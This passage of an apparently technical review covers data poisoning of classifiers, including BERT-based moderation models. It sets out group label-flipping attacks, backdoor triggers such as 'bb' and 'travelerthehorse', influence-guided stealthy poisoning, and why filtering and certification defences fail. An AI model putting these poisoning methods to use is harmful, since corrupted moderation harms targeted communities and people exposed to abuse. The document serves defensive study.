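TRIM assumes that poisoned examples are the ones a model fits worst. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018), an earlier paper by Jagielski, Oprea and others, introduced it for regression, which predicts numbers instead of categories. The owner estimates the number of poisoned examples, m. TRIM trains a model, computes the loss on every training example, sets aside the m examples with the highest loss, and trains again on the rest. It then recomputes the loss on every example, including those it set aside, and repeats until the selection stops changing. In the regression tests, this brought the error within 1% of the error of a model trained without poison.

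According to *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020), an estimate of m that is too low leaves poison in the data, and one that is too high removes good examples that the model needs. Jagielski and colleagues gave the filters the exact number of poisoned examples, so their results show the best an owner could expect.

SEVER uses gradients instead of losses. An example's gradient describes how the model's weights would have to change to fit that example better. SEVER finds the direction in which the training examples' gradients vary most, scores each example by how far its gradient lies along that direction, removes the highest-scoring examples and retrains. It assumes that poisoned examples must have unusually large gradients in one direction to affect the model.

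The table shows target damage on faces, in percentage points, when only the network's last layer was trainable. Each figure is the average for the four worst-hit clusters for which Jagielski and colleagues report results.

| α | No defence | TRIM | SEVER |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 13 | 2 | 5 |
| 1 | 19 | 14 | 9 |
| 2 | 33 | 12 | 18 |

The averages combine very different results. At α = 2, TRIM eliminated all 48 points of damage in the worst cluster, but in the fourth-worst the damage rose from 24 points to 26. The gains are probably somewhat inflated, because the clusters were chosen for doing badly in one training run and each has only a few dozen test photographs. Some of them would have done better in a second run without any filter.

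On film reviews, TRIM didn't reduce the damage when the researchers fine-tuned only BERT's last layers, but reduced it by about 8% when they fine-tuned the whole model.

### When the filter removes the correct examples

A filter based on loss can make an attack worse. Suppose the attacker adds 1,000 garlic posts labelled "acceptable" to the platform's 500 correctly labelled ones, and the classifier can't distinguish the two sets. It fits the data best by giving every garlic post a 2/3 probability of being acceptable. The loss is 0.41 on each mislabelled post and 1.10 on each correct one. If the owner tells TRIM to drop the 1,000 posts with the highest loss, it will probably drop all 500 correct garlic posts and 500 unrelated ones. The only garlic posts left to train the next model are mislabelled, so it classifies the claim as acceptable with near certainty. If the attacker adds only 250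 mislabelled posts, they have a higher loss than the correct ones, and TRIM removes them.

SEVER has the same weakness. In logistic regression, an example's gradient is its features multiplied by the difference between the predicted probability and the label. That difference is 2/3 for the correct posts and 1/3 for the mislabelled ones. SEVER's suspicion scores depend on the square of this difference, so the correct posts score four times as high as the mislabelled ones.

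Jagielski and colleagues saw this happen on their small artificial dataset, where 30 poisoned points outnumbered a group's 20 real ones. TRIM misidentified the real points as poisoned and removed them, which increased the model's error on the group. SEVER gave similar results.

Researchers who study accidental label errors usually assume that this situation does not occur. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) calls errors "class-preserving" if the correct label remains the most likely one for every possible input. *LiLAW* (2025) relies on a similar condition for whole categories, and cites a proof that correctly labelled examples then tend to have lower loss than mislabelled ones. Labels flipped at random satisfy both conditions even at high rates. A group attack with α above 1 breaks the stricter, per-input condition inside the target group, even if only about 1% of all labels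 are wrong.

TRIM's biggest success on the face data came at α = 2, so a poisoned majority doesn't always defeat it. This is probably because a model with only its last layer trainable can't treat one cluster very differently from similar faces elsewhere in the data. Those other faces have correct labels, so the poisoned ones still have a high loss. A fully fine-tuned BERT can learn the poisoned group separately, so the poisoned texts no longer have a high loss.

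### Splitting each category in two

Activation clustering, which Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, uses the model's internal activity instead of its errors. The owner trains a network on the suspect data and records the last hidden layer's output for every training example, which is essentially the example's embedding. Within each category, the owner then reduces each embedding to about ten numbers and uses k-means to divide the embeddings into two clusters. The idea is that a network puts ordinary and poisoned examples in the same category for different reasons, and the embeddings reflect the difference.

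K-means always returns two clusters, even if the data is clean, so the owner still has to decide whether one of them is poison. Chen and colleagues suggest three tests:

- Poison should form the smaller cluster, on the assumption that the attacker controls less than half of the category. Clean categories usually split fairly evenly, and 70 to 30 at worst.
- The two clusters should be clearly separated, as measured by a silhouette score.
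- A new model trained without the suspicious cluster should put most of that cluster in a different category. This test worked best.

In their one experiment on text, they added the word "travelerthehorse" to positive film reviews and labelled them "negative", so that the poisoned reviews made up about a tenth of the negative ones. Activation clustering found every poisoned review. The most common words in the smaller cluster included "good", "fun" and the trigger word, which would look odd to anyone checking negative reviews.

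The silhouette test may be unreliable. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), many sets of clean images had higher silhouette scores than sets that included backdoored images.

Spectral signatures, from Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, starts from the same embeddings but gives each example an outlier score. For each category, the owner averages the embeddings R(x) to get a mean μ and finds v, the direction in which the embeddings vary most. The score is

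score(x) = ((R(x) − μ) · v)²

The owner assumes that at most ε examples are poisoned, removes the 1.5ε examples with the highest scores in each category, and retrains the model. On CIFAR-10 photographs with a trigger of a few altered pixels, this brought the backdoor's success rate to within 1% of the rate for a clean model.

### Why these filters miss a group

Jagielski and colleagues applied both backdoor filters to the cluster most affected by the attack in each dataset, with α = 1 for the faces and α = 2 for the film reviews.

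| Data and filter | Poison found | Training set discarded | Target damage before | Target damage after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film reviews, activation clustering | 44.7% | 31.1% | 50.6 | 47.7 |
| Film reviews, spectral signatures | 13.3% | 15% | 50.6 | 51.7 |
| Faces, activation clustering | 100% | 25.7% | 22.2 | 18.8 |
| Faces, spectral signatures | 45.0% | 15% | 22.2 | 29.0 |

Discarding 15% of the film reviews at random would catch 15% of the poison on average, so spectral signatures did no better than chance. Activation clustering did somewhat better, but it discarded about 3,850 clean reviews to catch about 115 poisoned ones. If it also removed 31% of the clean reviews in the target cluster, the poisoning ratio would have fallen only from 2 to about 1.6, which would explain why the damage barely changed.

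Activation clustering found all the poison in the face data, but the cluster still lost 18.8 points because the filter removed a quarter of the training set.

Both filters work only if the poison stands out within its category, and a poisoned group is usually too small to do so. In the film-review experiment, the poison made up about 4% of the reviews with the attacker's label. If 40,000 of the platform's posts are acceptable, 501 mislabelled garlic posts are 1.2% of that category. K-means will almost certainly split these 40,501 posts on every subject into two clusters by something broader, such as length or style. The retraining test would probably work if k-means had isolated the garlic posts, since a model trained without them would learn from the 500 correctly labelled ones that the claim is misleading.

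Tran and colleagues prove that their method separates poisoned from clean examples when the distance between their averages is at least σ√(6/ε), where ε is the poisoned share of the category and σ is an upper limit on the examples' spread in any direction. That distance is 7.7σ for a share of 10%, 12σ for 4% and 22σ for 1.2%. The method can succeed at shorter distances, but a smaller group has to be much farther from the clean examples for the guarantee to hold. A trigger helps the method because the network learns to amplify it, but garlic posts contain no such signal.

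### When ordinary errors fill a subgroup

Annotators sometimes mislabel a whole group by accident, so a cluster of wrong labels doesn't prove that somebody attacked the data. Bai, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Subclass-Dominant Label Noise*, give the example of an inexperienced annotator who labels most Sphynx cats as dogs because the cats have no whiskers. They also found T-shirts meant for sleeping labelled as underwear in a collection of over a million clothing photographs.

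Many methods for handling label errors trust the examples that a network learns early and consistently, because networks usually fit common patterns before odd labels (*Enhancing Sample Selection Against Label Noise*, 2025). Bai and colleagues labelled all the photographs of landed airplanes in CIFAR-10 as cars, which made 2.7% of the labels wrong. The network learned these wrong labels early because the landed planes resembled each other and all had the same label.

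Their own method, NoiseCluster, trains for longer. It clusters the embeddings within each category, treats the largest cluster as correct, and gives every other cluster the label of the examples closest to it. They tested it on photographs in 20 categories of five subclasses each, after relabelling part of one subclass in every category as the next category. With 12% of all labels wrong, NoiseCluster reached 80.2% accuracy, compared with 72.6% for the best rival method and 70.4% without any defence. With 20% wrong, meaning the whole subclass was mislabelled, the figures were 72.7%, 67.0% and 65.2%.

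NoiseCluster would be harder to use on the platform's posts. "Acceptable" covers hundreds of subjects, so its largest cluster holds only a small share of its posts. The 500 correctly labelled garlic posts are also a small cluster, and the posts closest to them are the mislabelled ones, so the method could change the correct labels instead of the wrong ones. Bai and colleagues also warn that it may fail when correct and mislabelled examples have similar meanings, which is likely with garlic claims and their denials.

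*No Subclass Left Behind* (2020) suggests also discarding small clusters that the model classifies badly. On images, its clustering method tolerated random label errors as long as each category had fewer wrong labels than its smallest real subgroup had members. Beyond that point, errors become hard to tell from real minority subgroups.

The best evidence on clustered errors in text comes from scanned documents. For *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) had seven students check all 400,000 labels in a collection sorted into 16 types, such as letters and invoices. The check took about two years. About 10.5% of the labels were wrong, and the errors followed patterns. For example, 84% of the documents originally labeled as letters and then relabeled were memos.

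They then tested confident learning, a common automatic check that compares each label with the predictions of a model trained on the same labels. Using BERT's predictions, it found 22.5% of the wrong labels in the test set, and slightly under half of the documents it flagged were mislabeled. Among letters, where 31% of the labels were wrong, the check found an average of 12% of the errors across eleven models. Among presentations, where 6% were wrong, it found 40%. A model trained on consistent errors learns to repeat them, so its predictions match the wrong labels. Nobody planted these errors, but a poisoned group would probably cause the same problem.

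### Checking labels cluster by cluster

An owner can avoid this problem by getting new labels from a source that the attacker didn't influence. Checking every post takes a lot of work, so the owner could cluster the posts by embedding, ignoring their labels, and have trusted people relabel a few from each cluster. As Gupta and Krishna note, relabelling is likely to catch flipped labels.

Suppose the 500 correct and 501 mislabelled garlic posts form a cluster of their own. A rater who checks ten of them at random has a 99.9% chance of finding at least one wrong label (1 − (500/1,001)^10). If the cluster also contains 9,000 correctly labelled posts on other subjects, the chance falls to about 40%, and the rater would have to check 59 posts to raise it to 95%. These figures are calculations for an imaginary platform, not experimental results.

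A single wrong label is weak evidence of poisoning, though, because clean data also contains errors. *Data filtering methods for training language models* (2026) cites an average error rate of 3.4% in the test sets of ten popular datasets. At that rate, about 29% of clean clusters would show at least one error in ten checks. If the owner investigates only clusters with three or more errors, a platform with 100 clusters would have a false alarm roughly once every two or three audits. With this rule, the owner would investigate a garlic cluster about 95% of the time, but the large mixed cluster only about 4% of the time. The check therefore depends on whether the owner's clusters match the attacker's group, which the owner can't know in advance. Smaller clusters improve the odds but require more checks.

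If the recent rumour's five correctly labelled posts and 300 mislabelled ones formed their own cluster, sampling would work especially well, because nearly every post checked would be mislabelled. Looking for clusters with mixed labels takes less work but would miss this one, because 98% of its labels agree. Mixed labels can also be correct, as in a cluster that contains both a claim and its denials.

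Sampling can also miss patterns that only a complete review reveals. Larson and Leach first estimated their collection's error rate from a sample of 16,000 training documents. In the full review of the training documents, the rate was 0.9 points higher, more than sampling error would explain. They suggest that people who read a whole category notice more borderline documents and more recurring mistakes.

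### Language models as label checkers

A language model can check every post, so the result doesn't depend on which posts are sampled. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that ChatGPT labelled text about 25 percentage points more accurately than crowd workers, at a thirtieth of the cost. Current models are probably more accurate and cheaper.

Suppose a trusted model makes random mistakes on 10% of posts. It would disagree with about 10% of the labels in a clean cluster, 50% in the garlic cluster and 14% in the cluster with 9,000 other posts. The 50% would be obvious. The 14% would be statistically clear in a cluster of 10,000 if the model's error rate were the same for every subject, but that rate probably varies between subjects by more than four points.

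In recent projects, language models choose which labels people should check again. For *LAMUS* (2026), a collection of sentences from US court decisions, GPT flagged sentences whose label it disagreed with, and people reread these in context. This reduced the number of mislabelled sentences by nearly a fifth. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) uses language models similarly on two sets of English sentences translated into formal logic, where about 42% of the examples had errors. *ZeroED* (2025) checks tables of data. It clusters similar entries, has a language model write guidelines for each column, and then has the model judge only representative entries from each cluster. None of these projects tested its checks on a planted group attack.

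Using several models adds less protection than it seems. The standard statistical methods for combining labels assume that annotators make mistakes independently, but language models learn from similar data and share many of their errors. *IFRS Compliance Verification* cites work showing that these shared errors can make the combined label wrong when the best estimate would have been right. New rumours are a particular risk because the models' training data may contain nothing about them.

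### Tracing an error back to its source

Once somebody notices that the classifier has accepted a garlic post, the owner can look for the training examples that caused the error, without having to guess which group the attacker chose. Tran and colleagues point out that this kind of tracing suits attacks that cause errors on ordinary inputs, and doesn't directly apply to backdoors.

The best-known tool is influence functions, which attackers can also use to design poison. The owner uses them to estimate how much each training example contributed to the error. In a simplified version for logistic regression, let p be the probability of "acceptable" that the model gives the wrongly accepted post, and p′ the probability it gives a training post labelled "acceptable". One training step on that training post raises the loss on the wrongly accepted post in proportion to

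p (1 − p′) (x · x′)

where x and x′ are the two posts' embeddings. The score is high if the training post is similar and the model hasn't fully fitted its label. The second condition causes trouble because a successful attack leaves the poison well fitted. With p′ = 0.95, the middle factor is only 0.05. An unrelated post with p′ = 0.4 has a factor of 0.6 and ranks higher unless it is less than a twelfth as similar. Jagielski and colleagues also cite evidence that influence functions are unreliable for deep networks.

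A simpler approach is to retrieve the 20 training posts whose embeddings are closest to that of the misjudged post and read them. *Detecting and Rectifying Noisy Labels* (2025) also uses similarity between examples, to find and correct wrong labels. In the garlic case, about half of the retrieved posts would be labelled "acceptable" and half "misleading", although they all make the same claim, so a reader would see the problem within minutes. This should also work when the group is a tiny share of the data, because the search starts from the misjudged post.

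Someone has to notice the classifier's error before anyone can look for the poisoned data that caused it. People have a reason to complain when their harmless comments disappear, but not when their false claims stay online. To catch the second kind of error, a platform would have to check samples of the posts that its classifier accepts.

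## Limiting the damage when the poison is not found

An owner can notice an attack without finding the poisoned examples by checking a sample of the classifier's decisions against labels from people the attacker can't influence. Testing on part of the platform's own poisoned collection can hide the attack. At α = 2, two thirds of the garlic posts in that test set would carry the attacker's label, so a classifier that wrongly accepts every garlic post would score 67% on them.

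### Testing group by group

Suppose the clean classifier judges 95% of new garlic posts correctly, and the owner has ten garlic posts with trusted labels. A sensible alarm would go off at four or more errors. The clean classifier makes that many errors 0.1% of the time, while a classifier that has lost 50 points on garlic posts does so 90% of the time. To catch a 20-point fall about as reliably, the owner needs 50 such posts and an alarm at nine errors. In their worst film-review cluster, Jagielski and colleagues measured falls of about 50 points at α = 2 and 20 points at α = 1.

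The alarm has to be this strict because the owner tests many groups at once. With 100 groups, about one round of testing in ten would still produce a false alarm. A random sample needs about 5,000 posts to contain 50 from a group with a 1% share. The platform's routine test set is already that large. Poisoning lowered overall accuracy on it by only 0.6 points, but scoring the garlic posts separately would reveal the attack.

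The owner can't separately score a group that nobody thought of, and scoring a broader subject hides much of the fall. If garlic posts make up 5% of the health posts, a 60-point fall on garlic lowers the health score by only 3 points, and the owner would need about 1,200 trusted health posts to notice it. Using narrower subjects helps only if the test set grows too, since a group with a 0.1% share contributes about five posts to a sample of 5,000. The attacker can also look for a subject that the owner is unlikely to list. Jagielski and colleagues suspect that there may be no substitute for careful analysis of the data.

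### Searching the errors for groups

The owner can also let an algorithm propose the groups. The simplest version clusters the trusted test posts by embedding and compares error rates between clusters. More elaborate methods, called slice discovery, search the embeddings directly for regions where the classifier often fails. A person then reads the posts in those regions to see what they share.

If 5,000 trusted posts are split into 100 clusters of 50, a clean classifier with 95% accuracy makes 2.5 errors per cluster on average, but the cluster with the most errors will typically have about seven. If poisoning lowers accuracy on the garlic posts by 60 points and those posts form one cluster, it will have more than 30 errors, which is easy to notice. If they are spread evenly over ten clusters, each will have three extra errors, or five or six in total, which is fewer than the worst cluster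 typically has with a clean classifier.

A search like this always returns a worst group, so the owner has to confirm it on fresh posts. Even a confirmed group may reflect an ordinary weakness, such as trouble with sarcasm. Comparing the classifier with a version trained before the latest data arrived would help, because an ordinary weakness should appear in both. The embeddings should probably come from a model that was not trained on the suspect data, since poisoned training may have moved the embeddings of the garlic posts in among those of acceptable posts.

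### Training against simulated label attacks

Some training methods try to make wrong labels less harmful without finding them. Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025) propose one called FLORAL in *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks*. It uses a support vector machine, which gives every training example a weight. Examples safely on the correct side of the boundary get a weight of zero, and those near the boundary or on the wrong side get large weights. In each round, FLORAL takes the examples with the largest weights, flips the labels of a random half of them, and moves the classifier one step toward fitting the altered data. Over many rounds, this should make the classifier depend less on any small set of labels.

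They tested it on IMDB film reviews, using embeddings from RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. Their attack flipped the labels of the reviews with the most influence on the model. The table shows the percent accuracy on correctly labeled test reviews at the end of training.

| Training labels flipped | RoBERTa alone | Ordinary support vector machine | FLORAL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 91.1 | 91.1 | 91.1 |
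| 25% | 86.1 | 88.9 | 89.0 |
| 40% | 77.2 | 85.8 | 86.4 |

At 40%, FLORAL beat RoBERTa by 9.2 points, but an ordinary support vector machine beat RoBERTa by 8.6, so the simulated attacks added very little on text.

FLORAL has not been tested against an attack concentrated in one group. Bal and colleagues used attackers who wanted to lower overall accuracy, and measured only that. On a set of artificial points, FLORAL corrected 25–35% of the poisoned labels by flipping them back. If poison outnumbers the correct labels in a group, FLORAL would probably flip mostly correct labels, for the same reason that filters based on loss then delete the correct examples. Those examples would have the largest possible weights, which FLORAL uses to choose the labels it flips.

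### Guarantees from a vote

A certificate is a proof that a given verdict would have been the same if an attacker had changed up to some number of training examples. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, get one by splitting the data:

1. A fixed rule assigns each training example to one of k parts. The rule looks only at the example itself, so adding a post can't move any other post to a different part.
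2. The owner trains a separate classifier on each part.
3. All k classifiers vote on each new input, and the majority wins.
4. The owner counts how many votes an attacker would have to change.

Suppose the platform splits its 50,000 posts into 100 parts of about 500 and trains a classifier on each. On a new garlic post, 80 classifiers vote "misleading" and 20 vote "acceptable", and the platform treats a tie as "misleading". Each poisoned post lands in one part, so it changes at most one vote. Thirty poisoned posts can produce a 50–50 tie, which leaves the verdict unchanged, and 31 can reverse it. The verdict is therefore guaranteed against up to 30 poisoned posts, or (80 − 20)/2. This holds however the posts are written, even if the attacker knows everything about the system. Changing the label of an existing post can affect two parts, because the altered post may be assigned to a different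 part. For label flipping, Levine and Feizi avoid this by assigning examples to parts with a rule that ignores labels.

The guarantee can never cover more poisoned posts than half the number of parts. To withstand the 501 mislabelled posts that would outvote the garlic group, the platform would need more than 1,000 parts. Each would hold about 50 posts, and about 61% of them would contain no garlic post, so most of the models would classify the claim without having been trained on an example of it. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) notes that voting defences can require thousands of models, and potentially thousands of times more data than a single classifier needs.

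On CIFAR-10 photographs, Levine and Feizi could guarantee that at least half of the classifications would stay the same if an attacker added or removed up to nine training images. If the attacker could only flip labels, the guarantee held for over 300 flips, partly because every classifier could learn from all the images without their labels.

The results on text are weaker. In *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020) used a different vote, among hypothetical classifiers each trained on the full data with some labels flipped at random. For a linear classifier, they could calculate a conservative estimate of the vote without training the hypothetical classifiers. On 25,000 IMDB reviews, the classifier was about 79% accurate with no guarantee. It was provably correct on at most 70% of test reviews against 10 flipped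 labels, 54% against 100 and 48% against 200. The last figure is below the 50% that calling every review positive would score under any poisoning. The features were averages of old word embeddings, and Rosenfeld and colleagues expect better features to help considerably.

### Counting the flips exactly

Assuming that one poisoned example always changes a classifier's vote is very pessimistic. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many flipped labels each classifier can withstand, then finds the fewest flips an attacker would need to reverse the overall vote. If changing each classifier's vote in the 80–20 example takes three flips, reversing the verdict takes 31 × 3 = 93, and the guarantee rises from 30 flipped labels to 92.

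Results on CIFAR-10 weaken the case for splitting the training data into many parts. The median guarantee was 219 label flips with ten classifiers and 173 with 1,000. When a single model was trained on all the data, some of its predictions could withstand up to 1,000 flips, or 2% of the labels.

The calculation is exact only for infinitely wide neural networks, whose training reduces to a formula. In one version, the network multiplies each training label, counted as +1 or −1, by its example's similarity to the new input, then adds up the results. The sign of the total determines the predicted class, so the best attack flips the labels of the most similar examples first. If the 500 garlic posts are all equally similar to a new post and no other examples are similar at all, the guarantee is 250 flips, as in a majority vote. It rises to 400 if the 300 onion posts are just as similar.

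An exact certificate therefore measures how much poison a prediction can withstand, which depends largely on how many correctly labeled similar examples the classifier has. For a learner that decides strictly group by group, no certificate can exceed half of the group's labels, because of the attack Gupta and colleagues describe.

The certificates of Mohgaonkar and colleagues hold only approximately for real networks, which have finite width, and were tested only on images. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* avoids the approximation by writing ordinary training as an optimisation problem and solving it, but such problems quickly become too large to solve. According to Mohgaonkar and colleagues, an earlier method of this kind for flipped labels could handle only a few hundred training examples.

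### From one text to a whole group

Guarantees for single texts don't add up across a group. If each of 50 posts about garlic has a guarantee that up to 30 poisoned training posts can't change its verdict, the same 31 poisoned posts may still reverse all 50 verdicts.

Counting the inputs whose guarantee is too small can also overstate the damage. Suppose three classifiers vote on three posts, and each is wrong about a different post, so every post gets the right verdict by two votes to one. The count includes all three posts, because corrupting one classifier could reverse any single verdict. But corrupting one classifier can't reverse all three verdicts, since the post it already had wrong keeps its two correct votes.

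Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, give a collective certificate for bagging, which is the largest number of predictions that one batch of poison can change at the same time. On a table of bank data with 20 classifiers and one poisoned example, guarantees computed separately for each input left 401 of 10,000 predictions open to change, and the collective certificate left 282, about 30% fewer. With five poisoned examples, the numbers were 5,314 and 5,070, a reduction of only about 5%.

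A group of similar texts would probably benefit even less, because the gain comes from inputs that depend on different classifiers, and similar texts are likely to get the same votes from the same classifiers. The method is still useful for a known group. An owner can run it on trusted garlic posts alone to get an upper limit on the damage to that group.

The table compares some of these guarantees with attacks that Jagielski and colleagues carried out on the same kind of data. The last column gives the poison as a share of the clean training set.

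| Result | Data | Poisoned examples | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median guarantee, Levine and Feizi | CIFAR-10 photographs | 9 added or removed | 0.02% |
| Median guarantee, Mohgaonkar and colleagues | CIFAR-10 photographs | 219 flipped | 0.4% |
| Attack: 62 points lost, average of five worst clusters | CIFAR-10 photographs | about 180 added | 0.7% |
| Guarantee with 54% accuracy, Rosenfeld and colleagues | Film reviews | 100 flipped | 0.4% |
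| Attack: 20 points lost, worst cluster | Film reviews | about 129 added | 1.0% |

Flipping one label has roughly the same effect as adding two examples, so the guarantees against flipping are closer to the size of the attacks than they appear. But the guarantees for photographs are medians, and an attacker would choose a group whose guarantee is well below the median. On film reviews, a guarantee of about the size needed to cover the attacks leaves the classifier barely more accurate than chance.

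Voting may still protect against more poison than can be proven. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) poisoned 10% of the fine-tuning data for chat models with a backdoor attack built around a chosen subject, such as Tesla or immigration. A vote of 20 models can be certified against at most ten poisoned examples, far fewer than the attack used. Yet in the worst case the attack's success rate fell from 48.9% with one model to 5.7% with the vote. Splitting the data may have left each model with too few poisoned examples to learn the backdoor. A group attack might fail for the same reason, although each part would keep about the same ratio of wrong to correct labels as the full data.

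Voting is also slow. With 500 small language models on one graphics processor, Ghitu and Wicker needed 150 seconds per answer instead of 0.3, though running the models in parallel on more hardware would remove most of the delay.

### Limits on sources

An owner can also limit how much poison one person can supply by capping the number of posts from each contributor. A cap of 1% of the training set would still allow 500 posts each, about as many as the whole correctly labelled garlic group. With a cap of five posts, an attacker would need 101 accounts to add 501. That would be hard for an individual but much easier for the spammers who attacked Gmail's filter, who had accounts in bulk. A low cap also discards good data on subjects that only a few people write about.

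Assigning posts to paid raters at random limits how many posts on one subject a dishonest rater can mislabel. A rater who labels a tenth of all posts would get about 50 of the 500 garlic posts. Mislabelling all of them gives α = 0.11, well below the 0.5 at which the worst film-review cluster lost 5 points. If the platform instead has each rater specialise in a subject, one person may label every garlic post.

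Caps combine well with voting. If the platform assigns posts to parts by contributor, all of an account's posts go into the same part. The 80–20 vote then withstands 30 dishonest accounts, however many posts each adds.

Records of where each post and label came from make an attack easier to undo, though they don't prevent it. Once somebody finds a few mislabelled garlic posts, the owner can look up who supplied them, remove everything from those sources and retrain. This helps less if the attacker used each account only once. *UTrace* (2024) treats tracing poison to its source as a complement to other defences when several parties train a model together on private data.

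Waiting before training on new data leaves time for complaints, audits and account bans to expose poisoned examples. A platform that waited a month could drop every post from accounts it had banned during that time. The wait does the most harm with new rumours, because the classifier has to judge them for that month without any examples. The platform could reduce this harm by using its own raters' labels at once and delaying only user reports and other outside labels.

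## What this means for content moderation

Moderation classifiers go out of date because people invent new insults and disguise old ones. In *Evolving Hate Speech Online* (Ali, Blackburn and Stringhini, 2025), an older hate-speech model's accuracy fell from 90% to 76% on newer social media posts, though part of that fall may reflect differences in how people labelled the two sets. Platforms therefore keep adding new labels rather than freezing the training data to keep attackers out, and anyone who can influence those labels can try a group attack.

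### Where fresh labels come from

Paid reviewers supply many of the labelled examples used to train moderation classifiers. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, explains in *How technology helps prioritize review* (2022) that each reviewer decision trains its technology to find similar posts, and that reviewers also mark which policy a violating post breaks. YouTube continuously feeds data from human reviews into most of its automated systems. A dishonest reviewer therefore has the most direct influence on the classifier. A 2026 survey of data poisoning, published by the Israeli security institute INSS, lists insider manipulation and crowdsourced labelling among the ways attackers can corrupt training data.

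On YouTube and Meta's platforms, a group that sends in thousands of false reports mainly influences which posts reviewers see. YouTube acts on a flagged video only after a trained reviewer has looked at it, except for spam and re-uploads of videos it has already removed. The number of flags makes no difference, according to Search Engine Journal's *YouTube Says Videos Won't Get Removed For Too Many Flags*. Meta lets its technology decide on some reported posts and sends others to people. Gmail's filter was more exposed because user reports could feed directly into its training.

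Influencing which posts reviewers see can still help an attacker. Suppose a group of accounts reports 2,000 harmless posts about a small religious community, and reviewers wrongly uphold 5% of the reports, producing 100 wrong labels and 1,900 correct ones. If the platform trains on all of them, the poisoning ratio is about 0.05 and the classifier probably gets better at judging the community's posts. If it trains only on the posts that reviewers removed, and its training set has 50 other harmless posts about the community, the ratio is 2. Meta's description suggests that it learns from every decision, but Meta doesn't explain what happens to rejected reports.

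A successful appeal replaces a "violating" label with an "acceptable" one, so spammers could appeal every removal and hope that reviewers reverse some of them. YouTube has a person review each appeal. Meta reserves the final decision on disabled accounts for people, but *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that wrongly banned users can often appeal only to AI. If the model that handles an appeal was trained on the same labels as the one that removed the post, it will probably repeat the mistake.

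Models that need few or no labelled examples are taking over some of this work. Meta's *Our New AI System to Help Tackle Harmful Content* (2021) describes a system that can enforce a new rule from the written policy alone, or from the policy and fewer than 50 examples. Outsiders have no labelled examples to corrupt if the system uses only the policy. A few bad examples in a set of 50 would matter a great deal, though staff presumably choose them by hand. A platform might also use a large model's decisions as labels for a smaller, faster classifier. If the large model consistently misjudges texts on some subject, those texts then act as a poisoned group, even though nobody attacked the data.

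### Two kinds of harm

A group attack can make a classifier let one kind of abuse through, or make it remove harmless speech about one subject or by one community. To let abuse through, the attacker needs abusive posts labeled "acceptable". To get harmless speech removed, the attacker needs harmless posts labeled "violating".

The evidence from text is stronger for classifiers wrongly rejecting harmless texts than for them accepting toxic ones. In the CivilComments experiments, the groups that lost the most accuracy consisted of harmless comments, while accuracy on the small groups of toxic comments barely changed. The poisoned safety classifier in *Rapid Poison* likewise rejected most harmless questions on the chosen subjects but few on others. The comments about Buddhists suggest that it is probably easier to teach a classifier to treat a name as a sign of toxicity than to make it overlook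 insults.

The same target damage also has different effects in the two cases. Suppose people write 1,000 posts a day about a community, and 20 of them are abusive. With 60 points of target damage on the harmless posts, the platform wrongly removes about 590 more posts a day, and many of their writers will complain. With 60 points on the abusive posts, 12 more get through each day. Those 12 may seriously harm the people they attack, but someone who checked 100 accepted posts about the community would find only about one.

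### An attack on single misogynistic comments

*The perils of stealthy data poisoning attacks in misogynistic content moderation* (Enneifer, Baccini and colleagues, 2025) studies the first kind of harm. The attacker wants a classifier to accept one particular misogynistic comment and uses no trigger. The attacker first looks for the comment's "opponents", the existing training posts that push the classifier toward misjudging it. A technique called TracIn finds them by adding up how much each training step on a post raised or lowered the loss on the target comment. Opponents of a misogynistic comment are presumably posts in similar language that raters found harmless. The attacker then adds copies or paraphrases of these posts to the training set.

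On two datasets, Enneifer and colleagues found that adding a small fraction of poisoned posts to the training data could be enough to change the verdict on the target, while the classifier judged other posts almost as well as before. The attack also transferred between models, so an attacker could choose the poisoned posts using a stand-in model. If those posts keep their original labels, as the design suggests, a human checker would have little reason to object to any of them, and this would be a rare example of a clean-label, trigger-free attack on text. The attacker needs to know the platform's training posts, which is realistic for a public dataset but much less so for a company's private one.

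The experiment doesn't show whether the error spreads to similar comments. If the poison also flipped ten close variants of the target in a test set of 2,000 comments, overall accuracy would fall by only 0.5 points and would still count as almost unaffected. Researchers could test for this by writing new paraphrases of the target after training and counting how many the classifier accepts. That number might well be small, because the attacker chose the poison to change the classifier's decision on one comment.

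A harasser would gain little from poisoning a classifier to accept a single comment. Meta says in *How enforcement technology works* that its technology is very good at detecting the same content over and over, so a platform that recognised the comment once could remove every copy. A harassment campaign would need the classifier to accept new comments of the same kind.

### Making a classifier harsher on one group

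*FABLE* (Liang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a group attack and aims at the second harm. In its scenario, one social media company plants a spy in another to spoil the other's moderation. The spy takes harmless comments connected with a minority group, inserts a trigger such as the meaningless word "bb", and changes their labels to "abusive". The attack combines a backdoor trigger with label flipping inside one group.

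Liang and colleagues wanted to lower accuracy and fairness together. One of their fairness measures is the difference between two groups in the share of comments that the classifier calls abusive:

flagging gap = | Pr[flagged | minority group] − Pr[flagged | majority group] |

The models tested were BERT, HateBERT (a version of BERT trained on abusive language), and a version of BERT with a method for reducing bias. The data were 16,672 comments sorted by race (Black or white) and 6,883 tweets sorted by gender. The table shows averages over five runs, with accuracy in percent and the flagging gap in percentage points.

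| Data and model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gap before | Gap after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comments, BERT | 73.6 | 65.2 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Comments, HateBERT | 75.9 | 66.0 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
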